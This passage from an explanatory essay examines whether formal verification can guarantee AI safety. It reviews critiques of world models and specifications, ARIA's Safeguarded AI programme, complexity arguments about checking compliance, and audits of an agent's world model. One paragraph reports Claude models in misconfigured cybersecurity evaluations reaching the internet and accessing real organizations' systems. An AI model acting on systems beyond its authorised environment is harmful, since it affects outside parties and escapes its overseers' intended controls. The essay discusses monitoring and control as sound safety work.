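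The value of ε must come from outside the model. If records show no such fault in 3,000 cancellations, its rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided future requests resemble past ones. The system itself can cause that condition to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car with an excellent test record may become less safe once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

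### Are there rules to write down?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

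The harms people fear most from AI are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares proposals for such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

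Dalrymple and colleagues think the laws of physics are known well enough for this purpose. Gravity at the quantum scale, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. They regard the enormous amount of computation as the main difficulty. Supporters of the approach also reply that a safety proof doesn't require a full simulation, since a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Some of their goals are narrower than Dickson suggests, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

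These replies succeed where someone can state a limit and has good reason to believe it, but they don't help with an unfamiliar virus. A model that permitted every effect the virus might have would permit serious illness, so nothing useful would follow from it. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about open-ended harms, including his example of misinformation, but too strong when applied to all guarantees about physical systems.

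Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but not to call the results guarantees. In their own example, engineers used better theory to make bridges safer without proving that any particular bridge would stand. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

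A correct proof about a machine does not show that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson notes that a buyer would have to inspect the hardware for defects and hidden changes, and that the user of an online chatbot has no way to check.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, began putting the idea into practice in mid-2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could be useful while acting only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. It has since dropped that aim. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

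The first change came in November 2025, when the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he had expected to select no team anyway, because general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy grids.

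As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists two areas of work, tools and applications, with a focus on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. It is due to end in late 2027.

The new focus is closer to what the critics had supported. Dickson favours verifying software, and Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to develop verified tools, though he doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety. Software is also a more promising subject because its rules are largely written down. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But she expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on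 the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check carefully.

### Narrowing the gap

Krentsel and colleagues argue that formally specifying the world itself would not close the model gap, because any such specification is itself a model. Even a proof that covers every course of events the model permits cannot show that the model includes every course of events that can occur. After adding c4 to the booking table, we can still ask whether the table omits a fifth outcome.

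Testing the system doesn't settle whether the guarantee holds in the world either, because some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test and others do not exist yet. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that in an open and changing world people can narrow the gap between the model and the world but cannot generally certify that they have closed it. This doesn't mean that every model is wrong. The corrected booking table may well include everything that matters, but no proof from the table can establish that.

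People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule, and they discover their requirements for a system by seeing what it does. For example, a company may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first refund of more than a thousand pounds.

The argument does not apply to cases with explicit bounds. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and returns the remainder when the sum is divided by 256. If the only requirement is that the output is correct under fixed logical rules, the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs and leave out nothing relevant. This certifies what the circuit computes, but not its speed, power consumption or heat tolerance.

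Limits on an agent's calls are more like the adder than guarantees about a refund are. Trusting that a monitor blocks every cancellation in s0 requires a model of the monitor, the machine it runs on and any other routes to the service. This is still a model of part of the world, but it is much smaller than a model of the service and its staff.

For everything else, Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring the important assumptions while the system runs. A monitor could check after every request whether b and r are both true, and stop the assistant if they are. The first customer would still get both, but the company would learn that its model was wrong. The proof shows only what follows from the assumptions, so a monitor is still useful because it helps detect when one of them is false, although some critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a real guarantee would make such monitoring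 pointless.

Krentsel and colleagues report that in three of 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models working on cybersecurity exercises reached the internet and accessed real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A proof that assumed an isolated environment would not have applied to these runs, but a check for outgoing connections could have revealed the mistake.

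### Whether a specification can capture harm

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that every specification of a concept such as harm is incomplete. Let O be whether something is really harmful and S what the specification implies about it. The *entropy* H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and the *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that if a concept is external to the system and depends on context, so that H(O) > 0, then:

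I(O; S) < H(O)

Suppose cancelling harms 10% of customers: the 7% who end up with neither a booking nor a refund, and another 3% who get the refund but have nowhere to stay. H(O) is then about 0.47 bits. The specification b ∨ r identifies only the first group, so it provides about 0.28 bits. Young proposes the ratio of the second number to the first, here about 0.59, as a measure of how well a system is aligned.

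But the inequality does not follow from H(O) > 0 alone. By definition, I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S), where H(O | S) is the uncertainty about O that remains once we know S. If S settles every case, H(O | S) is zero and I(O; S) equals H(O), however uncertain O was beforehand. The strict inequality therefore requires assuming that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Young bases this assumption on the premise that harm is external to the system. The premise is plausible for harm, but the mathematics adds little support for it.

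A specification can also be safe without being complete, as long as everything it permits is harmless. A rule that blocks every cancellation provides no information about which cancellations are harmful, so its ratio is zero, but it prevents all of the harm in the example. However, such a specification will also forbid many harmless actions, including cancellations that customers want.

Young's own remedy is to put physical limits on what a machine can do, such as its speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker, for example, responds to the current, regardless of what any software was meant to do. Like removing the assistant's cancel tool, this avoids defining harm in full, although somebody must still decide which limits are strict enough.

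### Whether checking takes too long

Young also argues that an AI system cannot reliably check its own compliance with complex instructions, because a simplified version of the problem is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT into the simplified version. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two meanings, and each condition becomes a constraint on those meanings.

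NP-completeness by itself implies only that no method solves every case in polynomial time, unless P = NP. To conclude that the worst cases take exponential time, computer scientists relied on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It stated that every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(εn) steps, for some fixed ε > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take time

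2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so NP-completeness no longer supports the claim that checking takes exponential time.

The worst cases may still be nearly as hard as before. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The algorithms also don't make checking faster in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version would beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only for problems with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, compared with about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The refutation does not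 affect Fischer and Ladner's lower bound for dynamic logic, which did not depend on the refuted hypothesis.

A more practical weakness of Young's conclusion is that it concerns the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the best tools solve most competition problems. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify, and reject any whose proof takes too long. NP-completeness would then limit which systems they can approve, without making the approvals unreliable.

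### Testing an agent's own model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to learn the world model when a system is too complex for people to model by hand. The risk is that learned models can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. But Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic, partly because an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

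Richens and colleagues showed that one can recover an accurate world model from the behaviour of an agent that does nearly as well as possible on *every* goal up to a certain complexity. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this condition is unrealistic. If a deterministic agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal is not perfect, then for any fixed standard short of perfection, it falls below that standard on some sufficiently long goal. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time.

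Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and the agent can see the state.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time.
- From every state, some finite sequence of actions is certain to reach any other state.
- The agent is deterministic.

Let p be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The test uses goals made up of at most n steps in a fixed order, where the best possible chance of success depends on p and on no other transition. The agent must achieve at least 1 − δ times that best chance on each of them. If n > 1 and δ < 0.5, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ such that:

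|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

The error therefore shrinks as goals get longer and the agent gets closer to perfect. In a small simulated world with n = 100, this bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier result.

Suppose the assistant can practise on a copy of the booking service that returns to s0 after each request, and we want to know whether it understands that cancelling leads to c1 with probability 0.90. For each r from 0 to 9, we let it choose between two goals for ten cancellations, reaching c1 exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If p is the probability that cancelling leads to c1, the smaller number is the better choice exactly when p is below (r + 1)/11. An assistant that knows the true probability first chooses the smaller number at r = 9, because nine successes are more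 likely than ten. We then estimate p as halfway between the thresholds for r = 8 and r = 9, which is (9 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.86.

The procedure reports this estimate and whether the agent earns a certificate. It calculates the range of probabilities that fits the agent's choices, allowing for the failure rate δ, and gives the certificate only if the range contains the true p. With δ = 0.1, the range is 0.80 to 0.92, so the assistant gets the certificate. An assistant that believed p was 0.5 would switch to the smaller number at r = 5. The top of its range would be 0.57, so it would not get the certificate.

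The tester must therefore already know p or have a trusted estimate of it, for example from a simulator or records. The procedure shows where the agent's model is accurate but does not reveal how the world works, so Lu and colleagues call it a scoped audit. They also prove that the tester cannot rely on behaviour alone, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal.

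In a simulated maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with an explicit table of estimated probabilities, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for a language model. Language-model agents may also choose actions at random, which the theorem excludes.

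The results weaken the argument that a dangerously capable AI system would show that accurate world models are possible. An agent needs to be accurate only about the transitions its success depends on. It can be completely wrong about side effects that don't matter to its task, and a safety specification may be mostly about those side effects.

The test can also fail to show whether the assistant knows about rare outcomes. Suppose cancelling leads to c4, with both a booking and a refund, once in a thousand requests. With n = 100, an assistant that knows this and one that believes c4 is impossible make the same choices, because both consider zero occurrences more likely than one. Both get the certificate and an estimate of about 0.005. Telling them apart would require goals of about a thousand steps, and somebody would first have to suspect that c4 could happen.
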